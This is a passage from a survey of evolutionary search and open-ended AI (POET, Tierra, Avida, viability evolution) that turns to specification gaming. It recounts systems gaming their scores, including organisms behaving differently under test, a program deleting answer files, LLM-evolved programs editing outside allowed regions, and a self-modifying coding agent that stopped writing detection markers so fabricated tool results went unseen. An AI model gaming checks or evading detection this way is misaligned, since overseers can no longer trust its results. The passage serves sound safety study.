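A second paper by Sipper, Moore and Urbanowicz, *Solution and Fitness Evolution (SAFE)*, applied the method to four standard mathematical problems with two competing objectives. Here the evolved weights set the balance between the objectives, so variety in the weights is useful in itself. On three of the problems, SAFE came closer to the known best trade-offs than the results in two recent studies. On the fourth, its average error was more than eight times that of the better earlier result. The comparison did not account for how much computation each method used.

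### POET and its obstacle courses

POET, which evolves obstacle courses and simulated two-legged robots, grew out of an algorithm called minimal criterion coevolution. In one version, a maze can reproduce if at least one robot can solve it, and a robot can reproduce if it can solve at least one maze. The algorithm doesn't rank the mazes or the robots, so robots are under no pressure to solve a maze well. It also discards a slightly harder maze if no robot can solve it immediately, even if some could soon learn to.

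POET therefore trains each robot on its own course. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, the original 2019 paper, starts with flat ground and an untrained robot, and repeats these steps:

1. When a robot scores at least 200 on its course, the program may make altered copies of the course, for example with wider gaps or higher stumps.
2. It tests a robot on each new course and discards the course if the score is below 50 or above 300. It gives priority to the most unusual of the remaining courses.
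3. It trains every robot on its own course with an evolution strategy.
4. It regularly tries each robot on the other courses. If a visitor does better than the resident robot, a copy of the visitor takes over the course.

A course counts as solved when the robot reaches the end and scores at least 230. When the number of courses passes a limit, the oldest ones are removed.

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) also reports using the same evolution strategy to train robots directly on five of the hard courses that POET had solved. Each course had five attempts of up to 16,000 training steps. The best scores on the courses were 13.6, 17.9, 19.2, 24.0 and 39.6, all far below 230. The robots typically walked up to an obstacle and stopped, because falling lost them 100 points and standing still lost them almost none.

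In a second test, the robots practised on a series of courses that became steadily more like the target. This often worked for the easiest group of targets but not for the harder ones. POET seems to have done better because it moved robots between courses. In one run, a robot on flat ground had learned to shuffle on its knees. A copy that moved to a course with stumps had to learn to stand up, and when it returned to flat ground it walked better than the original. When the researchers turned these transfers off, POET solved none of the courses in the hardest group.

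These are good tests, but they favour POET in two ways. The researchers chose courses that POET had already solved, as Woolley and Stanley did with images from Picbreeder. The gradual training also received only as many steps as POET had spent on the line of courses and robots that led to the target. POET was training robots on up to 20 courses at once, and much of that work went into branches that did not lead to the target. The results show that POET can find solutions that are hard to reach directly, but not that it can solve a particular course chosen in advance with little computation.

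Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) obtained similar results in *Enhanced POET* with 15 courses that were more varied. Direct training and gradually raising the ground both worked on some courses from early in the runs, but did far worse than POET on later ones.

Enhanced POET also changed how the program recognises a new kind of course. The original compared measurements chosen by its designers, such as the height of the stumps. Enhanced POET ranks the robots by their scores on each course and compares the rankings. If three robots rank in the order A, B, C on two courses, the courses count as alike, even if they look different. If high stumps on a new course reverse the order to C, B, A, that course counts as very different. This measure needs no list of obstacles, but it still needs a score for each robot.

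### Programs that only have to copy themselves

Tierra, a simulated computer that the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, did not score its programs. Ray started it with an 80-instruction program he had written, which copied itself into free memory. The system gave each program some processor time and occasionally made random changes to the code. When memory filled up, the system generally removed the oldest programs first, but it removed programs that caused errors sooner. Programs that left more copies became more common.

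Parasites soon appeared. One was 45 instructions long and had lost its copying instructions, but it could use a neighbour's. Because it was shorter than its host, it copied itself faster. But it could not reproduce without hosts, so its numbers fell when hosts became scarce. Some hosts evolved resistance. Other programs evolved to take over a parasite's processor time when it tried to use their code, and made it copy them instead. Ray had not written a rule about parasites, but they were possible because he had allowed programs to run each other's code.

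Tierra selected programs by survival instead of a score, but Ray still had to set rules that influenced which ones survived. If all programs get the same amount of processor time, short ones have an advantage because they take less time to copy. Programs in Tierra shrank to as few as 22 instructions. Ray could remove this advantage by giving longer programs more time.

*The phenotypic plasticity of an evolving digital organism* calls Avida the most widely used software for research on evolving digital organisms. These organisms are programs that copy themselves with errors and compete for memory and processor time. Researchers can add rewards, such as extra processor time for organisms that perform a calculation on numbers they receive. The organisms can perform the calculation in any way, but researchers have to specify which calculation to reward.

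Richard Lenski and colleagues used such rewards in 2003 to study how complex abilities evolve. The hardest task was to compare two numbers bit by bit and mark the places where they agree, using a single basic logic operation. An organism that could do this ran 32 times as fast. Eight simpler logic tasks were also rewarded, each with at least a doubling of speed. The hardest ability evolved in 23 of 50 populations when the researchers rewarded all nine tasks, but in none of 50 when they rewarded only the hardest.

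This is the same problem that Minsky described in Friedberg's machine, where the learner got little credit for solving part of a task. Copying alone was enough to keep the organisms evolving, but not enough to make them good at this calculation. Lenski and colleagues had to bring back part of a written goal, along with rewards for the steps on the way to it. (Avida organisms have also evolved to behave differently when a researcher tests them, which is an example of how selection can exploit gaps in a rule.)

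### Limits instead of rankings

Viability evolution is a middle course between scoring candidates and leaving them to copy themselves. It removes candidates that break certain limits and treats the rest equally. Mattiussi and Floreano (2003), in *Viability Evolution*, borrow an example from Darwin, in which two hungry dogs compete for the same food but a plant at the edge of a desert only has to survive the drought. Most evolutionary algorithms resemble the contest between the dogs because they rank candidates, while viability evolution is closer to the plant's situation.

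An engineer designing an amplifier, for instance, can set separate limits on its cost, noise and power consumption. If she combined them into a single score instead, she would have to decide how much extra noise is worth a saving of one euro. With separate limits, she can also add another later without changing the others. For a robot, the limits might be that it must not crash or let its battery run out.

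Random designs rarely meet strict limits, so the limits have to start wide. In *Artificial Evolution by Viability Rather than Competition*, Maesani, Fernando and Floreano (2014) tested a version in which the limits first include the whole population. The program then tightens the limits until a set share of the candidates falls outside, and removes those candidates. The survivors make mutated copies, and the program removes any copy that falls outside the limits. Once copies have replaced the lost candidates, the program tightens the limits again, and it repeats this process until the limits reach the engineer's targets. Each original candidate and its descendants form a family, and small families get more chances to reproduce, which prevents one family from taking over.

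Viability evolution found more distinct acceptable solutions than an ordinary genetic algorithm on nine of ten standard test functions, and did about as well on the tenth. It also beat NSGA-II, a widely used algorithm for problems with several objectives, on three mathematical problems and matched it in designing an electronic filter. But its runs took longer. Every candidate also consisted of only two or three numbers, so the results may not carry over to larger problems. The family rule accounts for some of the advantage over the genetic algorithm. When Maesani and colleagues added the rule to that algorithm, viability evolution was clearly better on only four problems.

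The method also resembles the desert plant less than its name suggests, because the program tightens the limits according to the current population, so a candidate's survival depends partly on how the others are doing. The final limits are also a written specification, suited to an engineer who knows what would be acceptable but not how to trade one requirement against another. A cook who knew how much salt was too much could use such limits to rule out soups, but not to find which of the acceptable ones was good.

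### Defining open-endedness

Many of the people who build systems like POET and Tierra want them to keep producing new kinds of thing, but it is hard to say when that is happening. Hughes and colleagues' definition depends on an observer who sees a series of artifacts, which could be images, programs or scientific theories, and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting artifact number T after seeing the first t. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

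- **Novelty:** for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T such that ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). If the observer stops learning at any point, there will always be later artifacts that are harder to predict.
- **Learnability:** whenever t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T). Seeing more of the earlier artifacts makes a given later one easier to predict.

A good textbook meets both the novelty and learnability conditions until it ends. To a student who has read only two chapters, chapter nine is more surprising than chapter three, but it becomes less surprising as the student reads the chapters in between. A tune that repeats forever fails the novelty condition once the listener knows it. A series of fair coin tosses also fails it, because someone who knows the coin is fair finds the thousandth toss no harder to predict than the tenth. The series fails the learnability condition too, because seeing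 more tosses does not make later ones easier to predict.

The definition has some practical problems. The novelty condition covers an endless future, so no finite run can prove that a system meets it. Whether a system qualifies also depends on the observer, because a person with a limited memory will eventually stop learning from a system that a larger computer could still follow. And a system can meet both conditions without being useful. For example, it could compose ever longer tunes, each built from the last, that no one wants to hear. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) uses the same definition but also applies the term more loosely, to systems that include language models with a memory and agents that change themselves.

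### Measuring it

Researchers in artificial life, the study of lifelike systems made by people, have mostly tried to measure novelty without considering how predictable it is to an observer. In the 1990s, Mark Bedau, Norman Packard and colleagues measured how long each component of a system, such as a genotype, survived and how common it was. Some components survive by luck, so they also ran a version of the system with random selection. They counted a component as a real innovation only if it lasted longer than luck would explain. Under this approach, a system has unbounded evolution if such innovations keep accumulating without limit.

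The fossil record passed this test, but the artificial worlds that Bedau and colleagues examined did not. Alastair Channon later reported that his simulation Geb passed. Its creatures were still far less varied than living things, which suggests that the test can miss much of what people mean by open-endedness. A later set of measures, called MODES, separates properties that people had tended to conflate: whether a system keeps changing, whether it produces things that have not appeared before, whether they become more complex, and whether different kinds coexist.

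Wang and colleagues count the new courses that POET creates and solves. A course counts only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for all the robots so far, including archived ones, and if some robot eventually solves it. But a rising count could reflect either new kinds of obstacles or more difficult versions of familiar ones.

### Why digital worlds run out of new things

This count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds with the original POET, but with the enhanced version it was still rising when the runs ended at 60,000. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the encoding. The original had only a few adjustable obstacles and gradually ran out of new courses. The enhanced version draws the ground with a CPPN, the kind of network that Picbreeder used for images, which can in principle produce any landscape. This explanation is plausible, but the enhanced version also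 had a new measure of novelty and a different rule for transfers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the encoding.

A richer encoding is not enough on its own. Tierra's programs could grow longer and perform almost any calculation, yet its world eventually produced mostly variations on what had already appeared. One proposed reason is that the world rewards too few abilities. A program can gain an advantage by copying itself faster or exploiting its neighbours, but it has little use for an ability such as arithmetic. Avida also rewards organisms for performing a list of tasks, but once they can perform them all, the list provides no further challenge.

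In nature, organisms create new ways for other organisms to live. Trees, for example, gave other species somewhere to climb and something to eat. Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley consider this one of four necessary conditions for open-ended evolution. The other three are that organisms must pass some non-trivial test before they reproduce, that they decide for themselves how and where to interact with the world, and that their possible size and complexity have no fixed limit. Soros and Stanley built a simulated world called Chromaria to test such conditions. Experiments in a single simple world can show that removing a condition does harm there, but not that the condition is necessary everywhere.

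Other researchers suspect that digital worlds cannot produce new levels of organisation. On Earth, single cells gave rise to animals made of many cells, and some animals formed societies. Each step created a new kind of individual on which selection could act. In most simulations, the programmer decides at the outset what counts as an individual, and nothing larger can become one. Rare innovations may also need more organisms and more time. Lenski and colleagues' populations each had at most 3,600 organisms, fewer than the bacteria in a speck of soil.

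These causes are hard to tell apart because they can produce similar results. Enhanced POET's count rose a little more slowly after 30,000 rounds. Wang and colleagues found that new courses were still appearing but that harder ones were taking longer to solve. The count could also have slowed if the system had been running out of courses. They still expect it to level off eventually, because there is a limit to the terrain that a two-legged robot with a fixed body can cross.

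## How evolution exploits what the selection rule leaves out

Automatic tests, human judges, novelty measures and simulated worlds share the weakness that an evolutionary algorithm copies candidates that score well or survive, regardless of how they do it. A robot that scores well because of a fault in the program that measures distance leaves many descendants, just like one that gets the same score by walking well. Researchers call it specification gaming, or reward hacking, when a candidate satisfies the selection rule as written but defeats its purpose.

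### Selecting for the error in a score

A score can be written as the sum of value, which is what the designer wants, and error, which is everything else that affects the score. Suppose 10,000 candidates have values spread evenly between 0 and 10, and 100 of them trigger a fault that adds 20 points to their scores. The other 9,900 have no error. The fault is unrelated to value, so the 100 have an average value of 5, like the rest.

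| Candidates kept | Number that use the fault | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 100 | 5.0 |
| Top 5,000 | 100 | 7.5 |
| Top 1,000 | 100 | 9.1 |
| Top 200 | 100 | 7.5 |
| Top 100 | 100 | 5.0 |

Moderate selection helps a lot by removing poor candidates, but very strong selection keeps only candidates with a fault that the selection rule misses, and their average value is no better than that of candidates chosen at random.

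If offspring inherit the trick, moderate selection only delays the problem. When the top 10% produce all the offspring, candidates that exploit the fault grow from 1% of the population to 10% after one round and 100% after two. When the top half reproduces, this takes seven rounds. Repeating the test exposes candidates that scored well by luck, as some of AlphaEvolve's probes did because of their starting weights, but a candidate that exploits a fault will get the same high score again.

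### The anecdote collection

Researchers had told each other stories about such faults for decades before Lehman, Clune and colleagues collected them in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). They asked for first-hand accounts on the field's mailing lists, received 90 and published 32.

Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks. To evolve walking, he scored them by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for legs or snake-like movements, but got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some adding a somersault to get further. He fixed this by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

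Peter Krcah had to change his score more than once when he bred similar creatures to jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into motionless towers. He then used the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. Some scores improved nearly tenfold, but these creatures were long poles with a heavy head that toppled head first, which swung the foot into the air.

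GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving their code, scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. When the tests for a sorting program checked only whether the output was in order, GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it had nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave every candidate a perfect score.

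Charles Ofria wanted to study how digital organisms cope with harmful mutations, without letting them become faster at copying themselves. His system moved every new mutant into an isolated test environment, measured how fast it copied itself and removed it if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same input numbers, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those numbers. They passed the test and then copied themselves quickly in the main population.

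Ofria changed the test inputs to random ones like those in the normal environment. This helped, but organisms then evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. The organisms did not have to understand that they were in a test, because the test removed only the mutants that copied faster while it was running.

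These stories show that specification gaming happens in many kinds of system, but not how often. Lehman and colleagues chose them because they were surprising, and suggest surveying researchers as future work. They believe a mismatch between the intended and actual selection rules is probably the most common kind of surprise in the field, but this is an informed impression, not a count. Published papers do not show how often it happens either, because researchers usually fix the fault, rerun the experiment and report only the final version.

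It can also be hard to tell whether a surprising result is an exploit. The researchers who built a map of gaits for a six-legged robot expected the cell for walking without any foot touching the ground to stay empty. The search filled it with a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Like Sims's falling creatures, this robot satisfied the rule in an unforeseen way, but the researchers wanted unusual gaits, whereas Sims did not want falling. Someone who started without a clear idea of the result they wanted would find it harder to decide which of the two to keep.

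### Five safety problems

In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues divided the accidents that machine-learning systems might cause into five problems. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (Lehman, 2019) applies these problems to evolution, using the example of an evolved controller for an office-cleaning robot.

The first problem is side effects. A robot that gets credit for reaching its destination may knock over a vase on the way, and no designer can list everything in an office that might break. Most experiments in evolutionary robotics never reveal this problem, because their simulated worlds contain little besides walls and the objects the task requires.

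The second problem is reward hacking. If the fitness function counts the messes the robot cleans up, the robot may evolve to make new ones. In simulation this wastes only the researcher's time, but with a real robot among people, even the first faulty version of the fitness function could do harm.

The third, oversight, arises because good measurements take time and effort. Testing how dirty a carpet is before and after each trial would be accurate but slow. Weighing the dirt a robot collects is quicker, but the robot can then score well by knocking over a plant and collecting the soil. A person can also judge quickly by glancing round the room, but may reward a robot that hides the mess under a rug. The practical question is how to combine many quick judgements with a few slow, accurate ones, which is the purpose of surrogate models.

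Safe exploration would remain a problem even with a perfect fitness function. The function can penalise a controller for breaking a vase only after the vase is broken, and a mutated copy of a safe controller may be unsafe. Lehman thinks avoiding such accidents requires an accurate model of the world, labelled examples of everything dangerous, or an overseer who can step in. All three depend on human knowledge or attention.

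Finally, conditions change, but researchers in evolutionary robotics often test a robot only in the situations in which it evolved, so they do not know what it will do elsewhere. Similarly, Thompson's tone detector worked only at the temperatures it was exposed to during evolution.

Lehman suggests that interactive evolution could help with nearly all of these problems, because a person who watches the candidates can object to things the fitness function leaves out. He recognises that the person's fatigue limits this approach. The approach also works only for harms the person can see.

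### The gap between simulation and reality

Engineers usually evolve robot controllers in simulation because real trials are slow and can damage the robot. No simulator matches the world exactly, and its errors help some controllers and hurt others. The controller selected as the best of several thousand is likely to be one that the errors helped, so it will probably perform worse in the real world than in simulation.

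Some of these mistakes are bugs. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and almost immediately got nearly perfect results, even for heavy bombers. He became suspicious and found that some forces large enough to wreck the aircraft were too large for the computer to store. The simulator recorded them as zero, so it rated those landings as perfectly gentle.

Other mistakes come from reasonable shortcuts. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved time by calculating the motion of small bodies in longer steps. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, the simulator pushed them out, and the repeated pushes made the robots vibrate across the floor. The researchers had to raise the minimum body size, increase the damping at the ground and change how the simulator chose its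 time step.

Scientific models have similar gaps. William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using a well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected the model, but the next result broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. The model had presumably worked well for the arrangements physicists normally study, but the search was not limited to those.

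Engineers can narrow the gap between simulation and reality by scoring slightly distorted designs, as NASA's antenna team did, or by correcting the simulator's predictions after real trials, as in the work on the six-legged robot. Lehman also discusses evolving robots in the real world from the start, which removes the gap but means that any bad mutation could cause an accident.

### Exploited evaluators in program search

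Program search with language models has the same problem, but the variations come from a model that can write sophisticated code. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, describes reward hacking as a frequent failure. One user's search defined a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. Before each search, an automatic critic checked the experiment for weaknesses that AlphaEvolve's developers had seen before. It caught common ones, but new ones still appeared during the searches.

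*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the best-documented recent case. When a language model processes a long prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token in a cache, which can take up more memory than the model itself. The researchers used OpenEvolve to evolve programs that choose which tokens to keep. Each program's score was how well the model answered questions about long texts after the program discarded most of the cache.

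In two of four runs, the best program scored 95.6, the same as the model with its cache intact. The researchers found that these programs kept every token. A correct program sorts the tokens so that the most important ones come last, then cuts off the rest, but a mutation had deleted the cut. The evaluator did not count how many tokens a program kept, so programs that compressed nothing received top scores.

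The researchers restored the cut and made the evaluator reject any output of the wrong length. On a fuller test, the repaired programs scored 68.2 and 27.0, while the researchers' best policy scored 84.6. The scores may have dropped partly because this test discarded 88% of the cache instead of 83%.

The same fault appeared in a longer run. By iteration 1,073 the search had found a legitimate program that scored 90.7, close to the best policy the researchers had. At iteration 1,264 a program that kept the whole cache took the lead with 95.6, and the search lost the earlier program. The new program contained changes to code outside the part of the file marked as editable. OpenEvolve did not enforce the marks, and its standard prompt to the language model did not mention them. Poudel and colleagues propose rejecting edits outside the marked part, stating the limit in the prompt and checking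 for outputs that keep everything.

Smaller gains can also be false. *Vulcan* (2025) describes a search for rules that decide what a computer keeps in a fast memory of limited size. After 50 rounds, the evolved rules seemed to beat a simple standard rule by 3% to 5.1%. But they stored extra information about each item and under-reported their memory use, so part of the gain came from exceeding the limit. In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found candidates that skipped one stage of their evaluation and still scored highly. They list reward hacking among nine common types of failure, based on 420 search records classified by a language model.

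Evaluators that are AI models have further weaknesses. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2018 collection, contains 26 stories from across machine learning. It includes two such cases that involve MAP-Elites. In the first, Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues evolved prompts that would make a chatbot respond unsafely, to find its weak points. Each prompt's score was a classifier's estimate of the probability that the response was unsafe. The search found prompts so strange that the classifier rated harmless responses as unsafe, and the archive filled with prompts that did not work. The researchers replaced the score with a judge that compared responses, which was harder to fool.

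In the second case, one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills that each puzzle required. The label decided the puzzle's cell in a grid meant to ensure variety. In a test that started from only three puzzles, the first model began to add comments that described simple code as requiring several advanced skills. The labels followed these comments, so the grid rewarded the false descriptions and looked full of varied puzzles when most of the code was trivial. The researchers fixed this by showing the labeller only the code.

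### What the remedies can do

Test cases kept out of the search and used only at the end can catch programs that fit just the examples they evolved on, but not faults in the selection criterion. A sorting program that always returns an empty list will pass on new inputs because an empty list is always in order, and a program that keeps the whole cache will also do well on new questions. To catch these exploits, someone has to add another requirement, such as requiring the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

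Cheng and colleagues recommend combining several measures, such as correctness, efficiency and robustness, with tests designed to break the candidates. This helps most when the measures have different weaknesses. But a second check that misses a few exploits may not help for long. In the example of 10,000 candidates, suppose the check removes 90 of the 100 that use the fault, and the other ten have offspring that also evade it. If the top 10% reproduce, candidates that use the fault take over the population in three rounds instead of two.

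A check can also inspect how a program works instead of what it achieves. In Vesper, the system described in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), a second language-model agent reads each candidate's code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Suspected exploits cannot become parents, which stops one inflated score from spreading through the population. But this makes the second agent part of the selection rule, and the puzzle labeller shows how such an agent can be misled. Ofria's first test was also meant to remove unwanted candidates, but it ended up favouring those that avoided detection, so it makes sense to keep at least one check that has no effect on which candidates reproduce.

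*EvilGenie* (2025) compares methods of detecting when AI agents cheat on programming problems that have been altered to make cheating possible. The methods are held-out tests, language-model judges, a check for edits to the test files, and human review. The results suggest that the best automatic method depends on whether the user wants to limit the damage or find every instance of cheating. *EvilGenie* tests coding agents rather than evolving populations, so it does not show how well a detector works after many generations of selection against it.

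People caught many of these exploits because the results looked too good, as with Feldt's nearly perfect landings, Krcah's tenfold improvement and the cache programs that lost no accuracy. A false gain of 3% to 5% is harder to notice. People can also misjudge what they see. Christiano and colleagues used human choices to train a simulated robot to do backflips, and also tried to train a robot hand to grasp objects. The hand learned to position itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object. They fixed this by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

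Another approach is to select less strongly or stop sooner. In the 10,000-candidate example, keeping the top 1,000 gives much better candidates than keeping the top 100. The long cache run would have ended with a real improvement if it had stopped after iteration 1,073, but the researchers could tell this only by inspecting the later program. A search score that keeps rising does not show when to stop, so this approach needs a separate measure of value, at least for a sample of candidates.

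Evolution can also look for the faults. Lehman points to a study that used a quality-diversity algorithm to find many different images that an image-recognition network confidently misidentified. Another study used novelty search to find unexpected behaviour in the controls of a car's door locks. He suggests that POET's obstacle courses could test finished robots in the same way. Such searches can find situations that no designer thought of, but something still has to recognise a failure. Testing soup this way would require a reliable taster. Hillis could evolve difficult lists for his sorting networks because anyone can check whether a list is sorted.

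Most researchers repair each fault as they find it. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) observes that each repair tends to bring new gaming in some respect nobody was monitoring, and argues that the cause is structural. Krcah's towers and poles fit this description. But Sims did eventually get creatures that walked and swam, and GenProg's users got working bug fixes. Repairing faults one at a time can be enough when failures are visible and harmless and the designer knows what success looks like. It is much less dependable when any of these conditions is missing.

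### Comparison with gradient-trained systems

Systems trained by gradient descent also game their specifications. Dharna and colleagues retell the case of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. A reinforcement-learning agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and circled there instead of finishing the race. It repeatedly caught fire but still scored about 20% more than human players on average. In a StarCraft II task that rewarded agents for damaging their opponents, the agents learned to let their opponents' shields recover so that they could damage them again.

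Rewards for novelty have the same weakness in reinforcement learning as in novelty search, which rewarded robots in the open maze for driving out into empty space. Peter Whidden designed an agent that played Pokémon Red and rewarded it for seeing new screens. It stayed in the first town, where moving water, flowers and characters kept producing slightly different pictures. He solved this by requiring a larger difference before a screen counted as new.

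Better search can make the problem worse. In the dungeon game NetHack, one task is to find a character called the Oracle several levels down. An agent trained with guidance from a language model achieved a 40% success rate, far higher than its designers expected, without leaving the first level. It ate a yellow mold, which causes hallucinations that make monsters look like other characters. When a monster happened to look like the Oracle, the game's scoring code recorded a success. Earlier algorithms had not found this trick. A selection rule that has worked well so far may therefore fail with a more capable search.

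Lehman left open whether evolution has safety problems of its own. Reward hacking is clearly not unique to evolution, and no study in either collection measures whether it is more common in evolution than in reinforcement learning. But keeping a population creates some particular risks. A single exploit can spread by copying, as in the 10,000-candidate example. Candidates that share a computer can also change each other's scores, as happened when a program deleted GenProg's answer files.

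A more distinctive risk is that selection also favors candidates that keep their score when they are copied with random changes. This helps explain why programs in genetic programming fill up with useless code. If all ten instructions in a program matter, a random change to one of them will probably do harm. If the program also contains 90 useless instructions, nine changes out of ten make no difference. The longer program scores no better, but more of its children keep its score, so programs grow until they are slow to run and hard to improve.

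Lehman and colleagues describe the same effect on mutation rates. Researchers let digital organisms evolve their own mutation rates, expecting better results, but the rates fell to zero. Most mutations are harmful, so organisms that did not mutate had a short-term advantage, but the population could no longer adapt. The effect went away when selection depended less heavily on short-term gains.

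## Whether safe behaviour lasts when agents keep changing themselves

Most of the robots, circuits and programs described so far stopped changing when the search ended, so a researcher could examine the final version. A self-modifying agent changes its own code, prompts, memory, tools or weights and keeps the changes. It has no final version, so a safety test of one version may be weak evidence about the next.

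Engineers usually judge safety by comparing what a system does with its specification, so they need another standard when there isn't one. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that safety research must come before the deployment of open-ended AI agents, and they define safety as keeping expected harm below a threshold. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, ask whether a system's existing safety properties, such as refusing to write malicious software, survive its changes. Neither standard requires a statement of the goal. Engineers can check that each new version still refuses to write malicious software, for example, without defining what the system should achieve. But they can only check for problems someone has thought of, and Sheth and colleagues accept that nobody can list in advance all the ways a constantly changing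 system might fail.

### Three levels of incentive

In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) distinguish three levels. The ideal objective is what the designer hopes for, including that nobody gets hurt. The explicit incentives are what the search rewards. If the search produces agents that can learn, the agent incentives are what those agents pursue.

In ordinary machine learning, the explicit incentive is usually close to what the designer wants, since a designer who wants an accurate classifier can reward accuracy. In open-ended search, the explicit incentive is more like a guess about which conditions will eventually lead to something good. For example, POET's rule for keeping obstacle courses was a guess about what would produce capable robots.

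The main example is human evolution. Suppose someone had started biological evolution to produce a beneficial intelligence. The explicit incentive would have been to survive and reproduce, which has no obvious connection with intelligence or benefit. Humans pursue things that helped their ancestors reproduce, such as food and sex, even when these no longer help them reproduce. People use birth control, and in rich countries obesity and drug addiction kill more people than starvation does.

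Ecoffet and colleagues think this gap has mostly been fortunate. People can reason about and question their desires, and much of what they value, such as love, justice and creativity, would disappear from a society that tried only to maximise reproduction. Safety researchers normally try to stop an agent from departing from its training objective, but the designer of an open-ended search might sometimes want it to.

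The example is less reassuring from the designer's side. Humans judge the outcome by human values, so naturally they approve. The designer of an AI system would be in evolution's position, and an agent that outgrew its explicit incentives might acquire values that people find terrible. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that agents would be more likely to arrive at moral views like ours if reasoning can discover objective moral truths, which philosophers dispute. They also accept that a very capable agent could devote itself to a trivial goal, such as making paperclips, while understanding that it is trivial.

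### Creativity and control

Ecoffet and colleagues see a basic tension between creativity and control. They imagine two societies that want to invent the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and publish everything, including findings that could help someone build a weapon. In the other, a central agency assigns the projects and restricts what scientists may tell each other, which makes such accidents less likely but slows the invention. Ecoffet and colleagues do not know how to get most of the benefit of the first society with the safety of the second, and they offer few firm recommendations.

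The evidence from living things is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in 30 generations, so selection can sometimes make an animal much safer to be around. But cane toads released in Australia to solve a problem did great ecological damage and left that problem unsolved. The fox breeders could choose the parents in every generation, whereas nobody controlled the toads after their release.

Sheth and colleagues make the stronger claim that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety necessarily makes the third worse. Their example is OpenClaw, an AI agent that users can extend with shared add-ons called skills. Within 60 days of its launch it reportedly had more than 300,000 users and 5,400 skills, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the skill collection. This is evidence that security lagged behind growth, but one system cannot show that the trade-off is unavoidable.

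Some limits help a creative search. Novelty search, for example, depended on the maze's outer walls to stop robots from earning credit for driving off into empty space. A limit reduces creativity only if it excludes something worth finding, and designers often cannot tell beforehand which limits will do this. Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping exploration close to behaviours already known to be safe, which would rule out many bad results and possibly the best ones too.

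### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical AI that rewrites itself only after proving that the change helps. Nobody can produce such proofs for a practical AI system, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. Its system evolves coding agents, programs that let a language model read, write and run code. The agents change the code around the model, including their tools, prompts and workflow, while the model's weights stay fixed.

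The archive starts with a single simple agent, and the system repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few children have the best chance, but any agent can be picked.
2. The parent's test logs go through a fixed procedure that uses them to propose a new feature.
3. The parent adds this feature to its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on ten coding tasks, and on more if it does well enough.
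5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet making the changes. On SWE-bench, which uses problems from real Python projects, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best Polyglot agent had scored 38% on the 50 tasks used during the search, so the search score again exaggerated the gain. But much of the improvement was general, since the best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9% of the Polyglot tasks without having evolved on them.

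The archive mattered too. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored worse than their own parents, and the system did less well when it kept only the latest agent. It also did less well when the original agent made all the changes.

Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits, recorded every change and found no sign of harmful behaviour. However, the score measured only coding ability. They warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, self-modification could amplify a fault over the generations.

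### The agent that removed the markers

In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to use the same method to make agents more honest about their tool use. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to read a very long record of its earlier work, it sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and result. In one case it reported that six software tests had passed when it had not run any.

To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code add markers to the record whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could earn up to 1 point on each task for avoiding such imitations, and up to 2 if it also used tools every time it called the model. The researchers averaged the score over three tasks, told the agents not to change the markers and hid the checking code.

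After 150 rounds, one agent had an honest score of 1.67. It had inherited several changes that helped it detect invented tool use and remove it from the text. Agent 114 reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes in its lineage, but it did so by no longer writing the markers that the checking code looked for. The code therefore could not detect invented results, and the model could go on producing them.

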